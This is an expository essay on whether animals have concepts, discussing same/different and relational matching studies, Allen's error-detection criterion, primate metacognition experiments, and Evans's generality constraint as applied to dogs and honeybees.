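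Relations other than sameness can be difficult too. In 1989, Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues showed pigeons 80 pictures of a closed curve and a dot and rewarded them according to whether the dot was inside the curve. After 49 sessions the birds had not learned the task. The experimenters then colored the inside of each curve bright red, later used a darker red, and finally used black like the background. The pigeons could now sort the pictures, and they showed a limited ability to sort new ones. Without the gradual training, one would have concluded that pigeons can't learn this relation. But because their transfer was limited, it isn't clear how much of the relation they had learned.

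### The entropy explanation

Suppose an animal sees a display of 16 icons and has to report whether they are all the same or all different. It could judge how varied the whole display looks, as one might judge how rough a surface is, without comparing any particular icon with another.

Edward Wasserman and his colleagues measured this variety by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a fraction *p* of the icons are of one kind, that kind contributes −*p* log₂ *p* bits, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions over all the kinds.

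A display of 16 identical icons has only one kind, so *p* is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits, as it is for two identical icons. With 16 different icons, each kind makes up 1/16 of the display. Since log₂(1/16) is −4, each kind contributes 4/16 of a bit, and the total is 4 bits. With two different icons, each makes up half the display and contributes half a bit, so the total is 1 bit.

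An animal that relies on variety should therefore find the task much easier with 16 icons, where it has to tell 0 bits from 4, than with two, where it has to tell 0 from 1. Both pigeons and baboons do. An animal that simply checked whether the icons matched should, if anything, find two icons easier, because there is less to check.

Entropy also predicts which mistakes an animal will make when the number of icons changes. An animal that has learned to call 0 bits "same" and 4 bits "different" should still classify two identical icons correctly, since they also have 0 bits, but it should have trouble with two different icons, because their 1 bit is closer to 0 than to 4.

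Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001, in an experiment that Penn and colleagues describe. Two baboons and two people learned relational matching with displays of 16 icons, and both species could then do the task with new icons. Cutting the sample to two icons made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

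Entropy doesn't fit the results perfectly. If the baboons had chosen the display whose entropy in bits was closest to the sample's, then a sample with 1 bit should have led them to choose a uniform display (0 bits) over a completely varied one (4 bits), and they should have scored below chance on those trials. They scored at chance instead, which suggests that 1 bit was near the boundary for them. Small differences in entropy may look larger to a baboon than they do in bits, or the baboons may have used other information as well. Penn and colleagues agree that entropy isn't the whole explanation, and that the spacing and similarity of the items also matter. Even so, the one-sided drop is strong evidence that the baboons were judging variety, because an animal that understood the displays as "all the same" and "not all the same" would have had no reason to fail on only one kind of trial.

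The amount of variety in a display affects people's answers too, but most people distinguish sharply between no variety and any variety. They will call 16 icons different, or at least not the same, even if only one differs from the rest. That display has an entropy of just 0.34 bits, so an animal judging overall variety should tend to group it with the uniform displays.

### Bees and crows

Entropy is harder to apply when the animal sees one item at a time. Giurfa and colleagues (2001), in *The concepts of "sameness" and "difference" in an insect*, trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disk, and got sugar water if it then chose the arm marked with the same color. Bees trained on colors also chose the matching pattern when the experimenters switched to black-and-white stripes. Bees trained to match smells even matched colors. Other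 bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample, and they transferred that rule too.

A bee that had learned only about particular smells would have had no reason to prefer either color. The transfer also can't come from how varied a display looks, because the training involved no visual display. It could, however, come from something like a feeling of familiarity. If the bee learned to approach or avoid whatever it had just met, the same habit would work for smells, colors and stripes. This habit is as general as one would expect a concept of sameness to be. But the bee would only need to respond to whether it had just met the thing in front of it, without representing two things as being the same.

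*Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance in a "matching-to-sample" experiment* shows that fish can also match to a sample, at least to some extent. If insects and small fish can do this, either concepts of relations are very common or matching single items doesn't require such a concept. The familiarity explanation makes the second possibility more likely.

Relational matching is a better test here, because the animal hasn't just seen either of the pairs it chooses between. Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Crows spontaneously exhibit analogical reasoning*, trained two hooded crows to choose the card that matched a sample card in color, shape or number of items. In the relational trials that followed, the sample might show two circles of the same size, and the crow had to choose between a card with two squares of the same size and one with two squares of different sizes.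 The experimenters rewarded the crow whichever card it chose on these trials, so the rewards couldn't teach it the right answer. The crows chose the matching relation well above chance from the start. Amazon parrots later did so too.

The crows' success is impressive because nobody had trained them to match relations, but sensitivity to variety could still explain it. Two identical circles and two identical squares are both uniform, with 0 bits of entropy, while a pair of different items has 1 bit. A crow that had learned to choose the card most like the sample might notice that two cards were both uniform. It would then have extended its matching rule to a new property without being rewarded for it, which is more than the baboons had to do. It is less clear whether the crow would also have understood that the two circles were *the same as each other*.

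### The case against relational concepts in animals

Penn and colleagues think that no result of this kind could show that an animal has a concept of sameness. For them, such a concept must not depend on any particular cue, and the animal must be able to use it in many further inferences. They argue that an animal can pass both kinds of test more simply, by reducing each display to a single quantity, its variability, and following a rule such as "if the sample's variability is low, choose the display with low variability". Once the animal has that quantity, it can forget which items were in the display and how they were related, so it never has to compare two relations.

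Penn and colleagues' conclusion is much broader than this argument. They hold that only people reason systematically about relations between relations, and that this difference affects almost every part of thought, from analogy to understanding other minds. Young children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. They say there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of such abilities in animals, not just a lack of evidence that animals have them.

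The argument about the tests is convincing. In both tasks, displays of identical items always have less variability than displays of different items, so an animal that measures variability can in principle always succeed. The baboons' errors show that this happens in practice. *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, a philosophical thesis, argues instead that an animal can pass relational matching only if it is aware of the abstract relations of sameness and difference. Since crows and amazons pass, it concludes that they have concepts. But they could also pass by measuring variability, so its conclusion is justified only if there is some reason to think that they didn't.

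The broader conclusion is much less secure, because a test that can't show an ability gives no evidence that the ability is missing. In the same year, Zentall and colleagues concluded that animals learn many kinds of concepts, probably through processes much like those in people. They were more cautious about analogy, which they thought might separate people and symbol-trained apes from all other animals. That would put the gap in a different place from where Penn and colleagues put it, since some apes would be on the human side.

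There is also evidence that animals can classify things by more than how they look. Bovet and Vauclair trained baboons to treat two objects as the same if both were foods or if neither was. Two foods can look quite different, so the baboons couldn't have relied on visual variety. Penn and colleagues accept that the baboons learned a sophisticated rule that doesn't depend on any specific perceptual cue, but not that this amounts to an abstract concept of sameness. A baboon could more simply react to each object as food or not food, then check whether the two reactions matched. Even so, it would be comparing two of its own classifications, which is at least a step toward grasping the relation of sameness.

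The baboons and crows may have a concept close to UNIFORM without having our concept SAME. Uniformity is a property of a group of things, not of a single icon, and the animals recognize it among icons they have never seen. It comes in degrees, while sameness as people usually understand it doesn't. But to have a concept in the sense used here, an animal must also be able to use it in other thoughts, and matching displays gives little evidence of that.

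*Crows recognize geometric regularity*, by Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), reports an experiment in which carrion crows learned to peck the one shape out of six that differed from the rest. The crows could still find the odd one out when the shapes were four-sided figures, which they had not seen in training. They did better when the other five figures were regular, with features such as right angles or parallel sides. The crows could not have known where to peck from the total variety in a display, so they must have compared the shapes with one another in some way. They may have done it by sight alone, though, since an odd shape can stand out from its neighbors much as a red dot stands out among green ones.

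A stricter test would keep variety constant and change only which items match. The patterns ABA and ABB each contain two items of one kind and one of another, so both have an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the sample were ABA, the animal would have to choose CDC over CDD, and measuring the variety of each display wouldn't help. It might still succeed by noticing that ABA is symmetrical, so the experimenter would also need patterns without that cue, such as AABC and ABBC, which each have an entropy of 1.5 bits. An animal that matched these patterns with new pictures would have to track which items were the same, and Penn and colleagues' argument about variability would no longer explain its success.

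## Detecting one's own misclassifications

When a pigeon pecks at a picture with no tree in it, the experimenters decide that it has made a mistake. Colin Allen looked for cases where the animal treats its own response as a mistake. In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, he proposed that we may reasonably credit an animal with the concept of an X, such as a tree, whenever it does three things:

1. It reliably tells some Xs from some non-Xs.
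2. It detects some of the mistakes it makes in telling them apart.
3. It gets better at telling them apart because it detects these mistakes.

The proposal builds on Allen and Hauser's suggestion that an animal with a concept of death could change what it counts as evidence of death.

This criterion is attractive mainly because it could reveal what an animal's internal state stands for. Ants carry live nestmates daubed with oleic acid out of the nest. Suppose an ant saw such a nestmate walking, brought it back, and from then on checked other nestmates for movement before removing them. Real ants do nothing like this, but the behavior would be good evidence that the ant's state stood for dead ants, because an ant whose state stood for oleic acid would have had no mistake to correct.

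### Allen's argument

Allen thinks that only an internal representation could explain how an animal detects its own errors. An animal classifies something as an X because of how the thing looks at that moment. To detect later that this was wrong, the animal has to compare its classification with something other than that misleading appearance, which favored X. Allen argues that it must therefore have "an internal standard of comparison", which represents the world independently of what the animal is currently perceiving. He concludes that this representation deserves to be called a concept.

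An animal can compare what happened with what it expected without having any standard for what counts as an X. Neuroscientists call the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected a prediction error. *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility* reports a task in which correct choices sometimes went unrewarded. On those trials, the calculated prediction errors were large and negative for both rats and people. This kind of prediction error is about the reward, not whether the animal classified something correctly.

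An animal can also improve using prediction errors alone, as in Soto and Wasserman's model of pigeon learning. The model distinguishes cats from chairs, registers when a response turns out worse than expected, and does better as a result. If this counts as detecting a mistake, the model meets all three conditions, though no part of it represents cats. Almost any animal that can learn by conditioning would also meet them, and the answer to Allen's question above about whether conditioning involves simple concepts would be yes.

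Allen could reply that a missing reward doesn't count, because the experimenter has in effect told the animal that it was wrong. This seems fair, but the animal then needs some other way to find out, such as taking a closer look. A monkey might jump back from a snake-like shape in the grass, look again, and see a stick. But perhaps it has only classified the shape twice, as a snake and then as a stick, without registering that the first classification was wrong. There would be evidence that it had registered the error if it acted on it, for example by withdrawing an alarm call, or if it changed how carefully it looked at such shapes in future. This is why Allen's additional requirement of learning matters.

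The argument also has a gap at the end. An animal could store a detailed image of a typical tree and compare doubtful pictures with it. The image would be independent of present perception, as Allen requires, but it would represent only how trees look. Someone who sorts engine parts by shape has a similar image of a distributor. Error detection is therefore much better evidence of a concept when the animal corrects itself using a different kind of cue from the one that misled it, as the imaginary ant does when it trusts movement over smell.

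Parellada doesn't accept that the three conditions are mere evidence of a concept, like a victim's blood on a suspect's socks. Observers can check whether an animal meets each condition, but not whether meeting all three justifies saying that it has a concept. Two people could agree on every observation and still disagree about that. Parellada also considers it significant that Allen gives few examples of animals that meet the conditions. Allen says that error detection and learning from it had not been studied thoroughly. The shortage of examples proves little, since researchers often have to decide what to measure before they measure it.

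The disagreement affects what we can say about the pigeon model. Someone who takes the conditions to be sufficient must either say that the model has the concept CAT or make the conditions stricter. Someone who takes them only as evidence can say that the evidence is misleading here, as the blood on the suspect's socks would be if he got it there by trying to help the victim.

### Davidson on the possibility of error

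Donald Davidson also thought that concepts depend on error, but he demanded far more than Allen. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and are surprised to find the pocket empty, then according to Davidson you come to think your earlier belief was false. This requires the idea of a belief and the idea of a world independent of your beliefs. He held that having any beliefs requires these ideas, and that having these ideas requires language. Since he also thought that having a concept requires having beliefs, an animal without language would have no concepts.

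An animal that met Allen's conditions would satisfy part of this demand, because it would treat its classifications as things that can go wrong and need fixing. But it wouldn't have to think *about* its classifications or have any idea of truth. The psychologist Josef Perner draws a similar distinction: an animal can be uncertain, and act sensibly because of it, without knowing that it is uncertain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that Perner sees telling uncertainty apart from knowledge of it as the biggest challenge in using behavior to find out whether animals monitor their own minds.

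Davidson's demand is too strong, though. A person who expects one more stair at the bottom of a staircase gets a shock when their foot hits the floor. Their expectation was wrong, and they adjust at once without needing to think about beliefs or truth. Representations must be able to be wrong, or they wouldn't represent anything, but it doesn't follow that a creature has to understand that they can be wrong. Parellada adds that requiring language would implausibly deny beliefs and concepts to some people with language impairments.

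### Vervet alarm calls

Vervet monkeys are the best-known candidates for meeting Allen's conditions in the wild. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney studied their three main alarm calls. Vervets climb trees when they hear the leopard call, look up and hide in bushes when they hear the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and search the grass when they hear the snake call. Young vervets make mistakes in recognizing predators and in choosing calls, but they improve as they grow up. Parellada, like the philosopher Achim Stephan, thinks vervets appear to meet all three conditions.

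The observations show that vervets discriminate between predators and that young ones improve with age, but not why they improve. Suppose a young vervet gives the eagle call at a pigeon. The adults look up, see the pigeon and go back to feeding. From their reaction, the young monkey could learn not to call at birds like this one without noticing that it had made a mistake. The adults wouldn't have to be teaching on purpose. Cheney and Seyfarth found that vervets don't seem to take account of what others know. A mother who could see that her offspring had already spotted an enemy gave the same calls anyway.

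Other explanations are possible too. Young vervets may come to see better, or they may stop calling at pigeons because no attack ever follows. Parellada says that vervets correct their calls in light of past errors, not because they perceive something new, but an adult that calmly goes on feeding is something new for the young monkey to perceive.

Vervets also gradually stop reacting to an individual that keeps giving false alarms. Stephan thinks such behavior requires at least a working distinction between true and false. However, the listeners are responding to someone else's mistakes, and may only have learned that this monkey's calls seldom come before a predator. A dog likewise stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes before food, and nobody concludes from this that the dog thinks the bell was false.

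Field researchers could compare the mistakes that young vervets make near adults with those they make when no adult is close enough to react. If a young vervet improved just as much after mistakes it made alone, and only with the kinds of animals it had mistaken for predators, neither adult reactions nor better eyesight would explain the improvement well. Researchers could also check whether young vervets take a second look and break off a mistaken call. Without such evidence, there is good reason to say that vervets meet the condition on discrimination, but not that they meet the two conditions on errors.

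### Declining a test

Experimenters can let an animal act on its doubts by adding a response that lets it skip a trial it would probably get wrong. This method is part of the study of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. Jozefowiez explains in *Metacognition in animals* that psychologists had to find behavioral criteria for metacognition because they can't ask animals what they experience.

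Crystal (2019) and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describe an influential experiment of this kind, which Robert Hampton published in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set. If it chose wrongly, it got no food. On some trials, the monkey could decline the test before the set appeared and receive a food it liked less. On others, it had to take the test.

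With longer delays, the monkeys did worse on the tests they had to take and declined optional tests more often. They could have declined more often just because they had learned that long delays turn out badly. More importantly, at long delays they were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take.

Suppose a test shows four pictures, and after a certain delay the monkey remembers the right one half the time and otherwise guesses. If it has to take every test, it will score 50 percent from memory and another 12.5 percent from guessing, or 62.5 percent in total. If it declines some tests only because the delay is long, it will decline remembered and forgotten pictures equally often and still score 62.5 percent on the rest. If it instead declines half of the tests for which it has forgotten the picture and takes all the others, it will take 75 tests out of every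 100 and get about 56 of them right, which is 75 percent. A higher score on chosen tests than on forced ones therefore suggests that the monkey was responding to something that varied with its memory from trial to trial.

Monkeys can also avoid tests they are likely to fail when they have to remember more than one picture. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five pictures one after another and then had to touch whichever of two had appeared first. They made more mistakes when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they avoided these tests more often. Nothing on the screen showed how close together the two had been, so the monkeys must have relied on memory.

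*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether monkeys can judge how well they will do at a task before they try it. Four macaques chose between two patches of moving dots. In the white patch, between 3 and 75 percent of the dots moved together, so the task could be hard, but a correct answer always brought juice. In the blue patch, all the dots moved together, so the task was easy, but a correct answer brought juice only 10 to 90 percent of the time. The number of blue dots showed how likely the juice was.

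After the monkey chose, the experimenters rotated the patch by 90 degrees, and the monkey had to report whether the dots were moving left or right. Because of the rotation, it couldn't work out the final answer while choosing between the patches. Over 48 sessions, the monkeys generally chose the white patch more often when its dots were easier to read and when the blue patch was less likely to bring a reward. One monkey didn't show the effect of difficulty when all trials were analyzed together, but all four showed it in trials where at least 25 percent of the white dots moved together.

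This result has a simpler explanation, since the monkeys could see how orderly the dots were and might have learned how often each degree of order led to juice. Miyamoto and colleagues also found that the monkeys read the white dots more accurately after turning down a good blue patch than after turning down a poor one, which the researchers take to suggest that the monkeys were judging their own likely performance. But the same difference would appear if a monkey turned down good blue patches only when the white patch was visibly easy. The comparison is convincing only if the white patches are equally difficult.

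### The associative explanation

Critics of animal metacognition think that an animal can learn when to decline to answer in the same way that it learns any other response. Suppose a monkey has to sort pictures as sparse or dense, depending on how many dots they contain, and can decline to answer for a small but certain reward. It learns that answering "dense" is usually rewarded when a picture looks very dense, and answering "sparse" when it looks very sparse. With middling pictures, either answer is rewarded only about half the time, so the monkey learns to decline them. To learn this, it has to respond to what the pictures look like, but not to its own doubt.

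This explanation can also account for higher accuracy on tests the monkey chooses to take, without assuming that the monkey represents anything about its own accuracy. Suppose a picture just on the dense side of the boundary looks clearly dense to the monkey on 50 percent of trials, middling on 40 percent and clearly sparse on 10 percent. If the monkey has to answer every time and guesses when the picture looks middling, half of those guesses will be right, and it will be right on 70 percent of trials overall. If it declines whenever the picture looks middling, it will answer on 60 percent of trials and be right on 50 of every 60 it answers, or about 83 percent.

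Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004), in *Inaugurating a new area of comparative cognition research*, reported a strong consensus among commentators on their work that associative learning couldn't explain the animals' performance. But Smith, Beran and colleagues later accepted in *Animal Metacognition* that, according to theoretical work and formal models, simple associative mechanisms could produce what looked like uncertainty monitoring in some of the experiments.

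Some researchers have tried to rule out these mechanisms by withholding feedback on individual trials. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys received all their rewards and timeouts together after several trials, which made it hard for them to link each picture to its outcome. Others have changed the task, because a monkey that had only learned to decline middling densities would have no reason to decline a hard memory test. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown tested whether monkeys that had learned to decline hard trials in one task would also do so in other perceptual tasks and in a memory task. She found what she calls provisional evidence that they may use a general, private cue such as uncertainty.

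Monkeys might also decline a test because nothing else attracts them. If the decline button appears alongside the test pictures and none of the pictures looks familiar, the monkey may press the button by default. Psychologists call this response competition. It could help explain the experiment on the order of pictures, in which the monkeys could decline while looking at the test, but it can't explain Hampton's results, because his monkeys decided before they saw the test pictures. The monkeys may rely on different signals in the two kinds of experiment. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton, 2025) therefore studied both kinds of judgment, for pictures that monkeys were actively keeping in mind and for pictures that were merely familiar.

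Brain studies provide further evidence. In several that Subias and colleagues review, monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, became worse at judging their own memory or perception, while the memory or perception itself was largely unaffected. This would be unexpected if monkeys declined trials simply because of how the pictures looked.

A monkey may have learned by association to decline a test in response to its own weak memory. It would still be responding to its memory, because how an animal learned to decline is a separate question from what it now responds to. People may also judge their own knowledge by indirect cues. Monkeys make some of the same mistakes that result from this, becoming overconfident or underconfident because of features such as how similar the test pictures look. *The cognitive architecture of uncertainty* (Smith,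 Jackson and Church, 2019) argues that preferring associative explanations by default can hide how much some of the tasks require.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams offer a different deflationary explanation. They suggest that animals act on their assessment of each option's risks, or on feelings of anxiety or curiosity, without being aware of their own ignorance. They may well be right, but this matters less for Allen's proposal than for Davidson's, because Allen doesn't require animals to think about their own minds.

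Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor some of their own mental processes, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys is unclear. The consensus is reasonable if "monitor" means that something in the animal varies with how well it remembers or perceives, and that the animal uses this to decide what to do. But much of the evidence concerns memory for particular pictures, and a monkey can forget which picture it saw without misclassifying anything.

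### Noticing a mistake after making it

An animal that declines a trial has doubts before it answers, but Allen's condition on error detection requires an animal to detect a mistake it has already made. Researchers can test for this by having the animal answer first and then show how confident it is.

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace. Rhesus monkeys saw six pictures on a touchscreen, and then nine pictures at once, one of which had been among the six. They touched the picture they thought they had seen, then bet on their answer by choosing one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

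The monkeys bet after they had answered, so response competition can't explain their bets. But a monkey can bet low without thinking it was wrong. If the large reward is worth three times the small one, a monkey should bet low whenever its chance of being right is less than one in three. A monkey guessing among nine pictures has a one-in-nine chance, so it should bet low even though it has no better answer to offer. To have detected an error, it would have to favor some other answer, or at least reject the one it gave.

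People's confidence shows the same difference. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, people made judgments about sounds, at a difficulty aimed at about 84 percent correct answers. They were less confident after wrong answers than after right ones. But their average confidence after a wrong answer was between "guess" and "sure correct", so they usually hadn't noticed that they were wrong. Confidence can therefore track accuracy in people who detect few of their errors, and the same could be true of monkeys or of a language model that checks its own answers.

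Doubt can still help people find their mistakes. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, subjects made two decisions in the same trial. Those who had little confidence in a wrong first decision were more likely to correct it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and the strength of the evidence. A second decision like this is a better test for animals than a bet, because the animal can show that it now prefers a different answer.

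Other experiments measure how long an animal will wait for a reward after answering. An animal that thinks it was right has more reason to wait. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, four monkeys did a memory task and a perception task over 20 days. The researchers calculated the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′, where *d*′ measures how well the monkey tells the alternatives apart and meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well its waiting times distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A ratio of 0 means the waiting times carry no information about accuracy, and a ratio of 1 means they carry as much as expected from the monkey's task performance. All four monkeys scored reliably above 0 on both tasks.

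A monkey could get this result by using how quickly it answers. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* uses people's response times in place of confidence reports and suggests trying the same with animals, although the method hasn't been validated for them. If fast answers are usually right, a monkey could learn to wait longer after giving one. It would be using information about its own behavior, but it wouldn't have to represent what would make the answer right or wrong.

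Brain recordings have a similar problem. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* shows that researchers can estimate a monkey's confidence from neurons in its parietal cortex when it finishes deciding. The monkeys in this experiment had no way to express confidence, so it can't show that they used this information. To detect an error, a monkey would also have to use such information to reject its own answer.

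Chimpanzees have come closer to this. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Madagain and colleagues gave chimpanzees and children a choice between two boxes with windows in the sides, one holding a larger reward than the other. After the first choice, the experimenters turned the boxes by 90 degrees, revealing windows with lenses that could make the larger reward look like the smaller one. When the new view conflicted with their first choice, the chimpanzees looked into the boxes from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

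A chimpanzee that only reclassified the rewards would have switched to whichever now looked larger. These chimpanzees checked instead, so they seem to have treated the conflict between the two views as a reason to trust neither. Checking is better evidence of error detection than a low bet, because it involves both an earlier classification and new evidence against it. But it doesn't quite show error detection, since their first choice might have been right and the second view misleading. They might also have looked because the conflict made them curious. The experiment tests whether chimpanzees can tell which reward is larger, not whether they can classify something as a kind of thing, such as a tree, and it doesn't test whether they chose better after checking. The three-year-olds failed, but nobody doubts that three-year-olds have concepts, so we shouldn't conclude too much from failures.

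### An experiment on all three conditions

To test Allen's three conditions together, an experimenter would have to let an animal discover its mistakes without a reward or another animal's reaction to guide it. One could train monkeys to sort briefly shown still pictures into snakes and non-snakes by touching one of two buttons. Some of the non-snakes would be lookalikes, such as coiled ropes, garden hoses and curved roots. After each choice, the monkey would see a short film and could then keep its answer, or change it and have a short wait.

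For some types of lookalike, the film would reveal what the object was, for example by showing a rope unraveling in the wind. For others, it would show only grass. The monkeys would first learn to change an answer using unrelated categories, such as flowers and fruit, and would never have earned food for sorting films of snakes or ropes. They would get their food in a single batch after many trials, so they couldn't tell which answers had earned it.

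Later, the experimenter would test the monkeys on new still pictures of all the lookalikes, without any films. Each monkey would have a partner that had watched the same pictures and films but hadn't chosen an answer before each film. The partner's results would show how much a monkey can learn just from seeing which pictures go with which films.

| How the monkey does the task | Changes wrong answers after a revealing film | Later sorts those lookalikes better | Improves more than its partner |
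| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the look of the still pictures | No | No | No |
| Classifies the film afresh and ignores its earlier answer | Yes | No | No |
| Learns which pictures go with which films | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detects its own mistakes and learns from them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monkey might also beat its partner because choosing an answer makes it pay more attention to the film. The experimenter should therefore check that the extra improvement comes mainly after wrong answers, since more attention would help after right answers too. A monkey that showed this pattern would have been misled by how a thing looked and then corrected itself using how the thing behaved. A stored image of a typical snake couldn't easily explain that.

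A monkey that changed its wrong answers but did no better later would be harder to interpret. It might have classified the film again without noticing its mistake, or it might have noticed the mistake and failed to learn from it, just as people often correct a spelling mistake and make it again the next day.

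## Recombining the elements of thought

A monkey could learn to sort snakes from ropes, and even correct its own mistakes, without being able to think anything about snakes except that one is present. Someone with the concept SNAKE can reuse it to think that the snake is asleep, that it is under the house, or that the neighbor is afraid of it.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed that thinking requires this kind of reuse. According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* can also think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which they have a conception. Likewise, they can think that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* they can think about. They only have to be able to entertain these thoughts, not believe them.

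Evans's reason was that thinking that *a* is *F* uses two separate abilities, the ability to think of *a* and the knowledge of what it is for something to be *F*. Suppose someone seems to think that Ann is tall and that Ben is short, but can't even wonder whether Ann is short. If he could really think of Ann and knew what it was to be short, he should be able to combine the two. His failure suggests that what looked like a thought about Ann was a single response with no parts.

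The philosopher Elisabeth Camp gives the example of a dog that treats each of three other dogs as a hunting partner, a playmate or a threat. If the other dogs are called Rex, Bella and Max, the three roles allow nine possible thoughts, such as that Rex is a playmate or that Bella is a threat. The dog might build these thoughts from six parts, one for each dog and one for each role, or it might just have nine separate responses.

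We might be able to tell whether the dog is recombining concepts or has nine separate responses by watching how its learning spreads, since it could respond in all nine ways in either case. Suppose the dog discovers, while running from Rex, that a threatening dog can't follow it through a gap in the fence. If Bella later turns hostile and the dog heads straight for the gap, it learned something about threats, not just Rex. Suppose it also notices on a hunt that Rex can't turn quickly to the left. If it uses this both when playing with Rex and when escaping him, it learned something about Rex. A dog with nine separate responses would have to learn about the gap three times, once for each dog, and about Rex's turning three times, once for each role.

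If Bella is growling, a simpler explanation may be that the dog is only responding to the growl. It would be better evidence if the dog kept away from Bella the next morning while she was lying quietly, because it would then have to connect Bella in particular with what she did before.

### How much recombination is enough?

Even people may not satisfy a strict reading of the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, give the example of "Obama passed the health care bill". Swapping the subject and object gives "The health care bill passed Obama", which is grammatical, but most people couldn't say what would make it true. Whether they can entertain that thought depends on whether doing so requires knowing what would make it true.

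Evans left out combinations in which the property doesn't apply to that kind of thing, such as the thought that Caesar is a prime number. He also wrote that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

Peter Carruthers distinguishes a strong version of the constraint from a weak one. The strong version requires a creature that can think that *a* is *F* to be able to combine *a* with all its other concepts of properties, and *F* with all its other concepts of things. The weak version only requires it to be able to combine each with some of them.

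Camp's dog would need all nine thoughts to satisfy the strong version. It could satisfy the weak version with six, as long as it could think of each dog in two roles and apply each role to two dogs. It might, for example, be unable to think of Rex as a threat, Bella as a playmate or Max as a hunting partner. The gap grows with the number of concepts. A creature with concepts of 100 individuals and 100 properties could satisfy the weak version with 200 of the 10,000 possible combinations, or 2 percent. Carruthers's exact wording is even easier to satisfy, because it also counts concepts that the creature could acquire but doesn't have yet.

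Clapp and Duhau warn that the constraint is implausible if read strictly in every respect and trivial if read leniently in every respect. This is a good reason not to treat it as a pass-or-fail test. A dog with six of the nine thoughts would plainly be reusing something, so it seems wrong to say that it has no concepts. But a creature that could manage only 2 percent of its combinations would be very different from a person, and saying that both satisfy the weak version hides the difference.

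### Honeybees

Carruthers thinks that even honeybees satisfy the weak version. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances in front of the others. The angle of its dance to the vertical indicates the food's direction relative to the sun, and the length of each run indicates the distance. Bees that have followed the dance can fly to the place, sometimes hours later.

Suppose a bee's dance indicates nectar 200 meters north of the hive. According to Carruthers, another bee that wants nectar combines this information with its goal and flies 200 meters north. Once it has the nectar and wants to go home, it uses the same information to fly 200 meters south. The bee therefore uses one representation of a location in two inferences that lead to opposite actions. It can also represent nectar at many other distances and in many other directions. Carruthers takes this to be a simple form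 of reasoning from beliefs and desires.

Other experiments suggest that bees don't just follow fixed routes. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, describes one in which Menzel and colleagues caught bees after they had fed, carried them in a dark box to an unfamiliar place and released them. The bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeding place. When that failed, they searched until they found a familiar landmark, then flew straight to the hive by a route they had never flown.

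A bee could do some of this with fewer concepts than Carruthers suggests. It could store the direction and distance from the hive to the food, and have a switch that determines whether it follows that course or reverses it. It would reuse a representation of a location without needing to represent nectar *as* nectar or the hive *as* a hive.

A harder task would be to fly from a landmark to the food. Suppose the landmark is 150 meters east of the hive and the nectar is 200 meters north of the hive. The nectar is then 150 meters west and 200 meters north of the landmark, a direct flight of 250 meters (√(150² + 200²)). A bee that knew both places only in relation to the hive, and still flew this course on its first attempt, would have combined two representations of location to work out a third.

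Carruthers accepts that bees probably fail the strong version. He thinks that animal minds consist largely of modules, separate systems that each handle one kind of information. Bees find their way by the sun outside the hive, and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it. A bee might therefore be able to think that there is nectar 200 meters north of the hive, and that the chamber with the young bees is overhead, but not that there is nectar 200 meters north of that chamber.

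Aguilera Dreyse replies that if bees have minds like this, they don't have concepts. He imagines a bee with two modules. One is for recognizing flowers and represents green, yellow and red. The other is for navigating and represents the hive and the colors green and yellow, but not red. This bee could think that the hive is yellow and that a flower is red, but not that the hive is red.

His more serious objection concerns yellow, which both modules represent. Evans wanted to ensure that a thinker uses the *same* ability whenever it thinks of something as yellow. But if modules are as separate as Carruthers believes, the bee uses one ability to think of a yellow flower and another to think of a yellow hive. Aguilera Dreyse makes a similar point about the hive, which one module would represent by its smell and another by how it looks. Bees can't connect such representations through language,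 as people may be able to. He also thinks the weak version is too weak, because a module with a few built-in symbols and fixed rules for combining them could satisfy it even if the creature could never use the symbols in a new way.

Clapp and Duhau offer a different defense of the claim that bees have concepts. They point out that the constraint can apply only to combinations that are grammatical in the creature's own system of representation. If bees have one system for representing things outside the hive and another for things inside it, a thought that mixed the two wouldn't be grammatical in either. Bees could then be unable to think it without violating even the strong version of the constraint.

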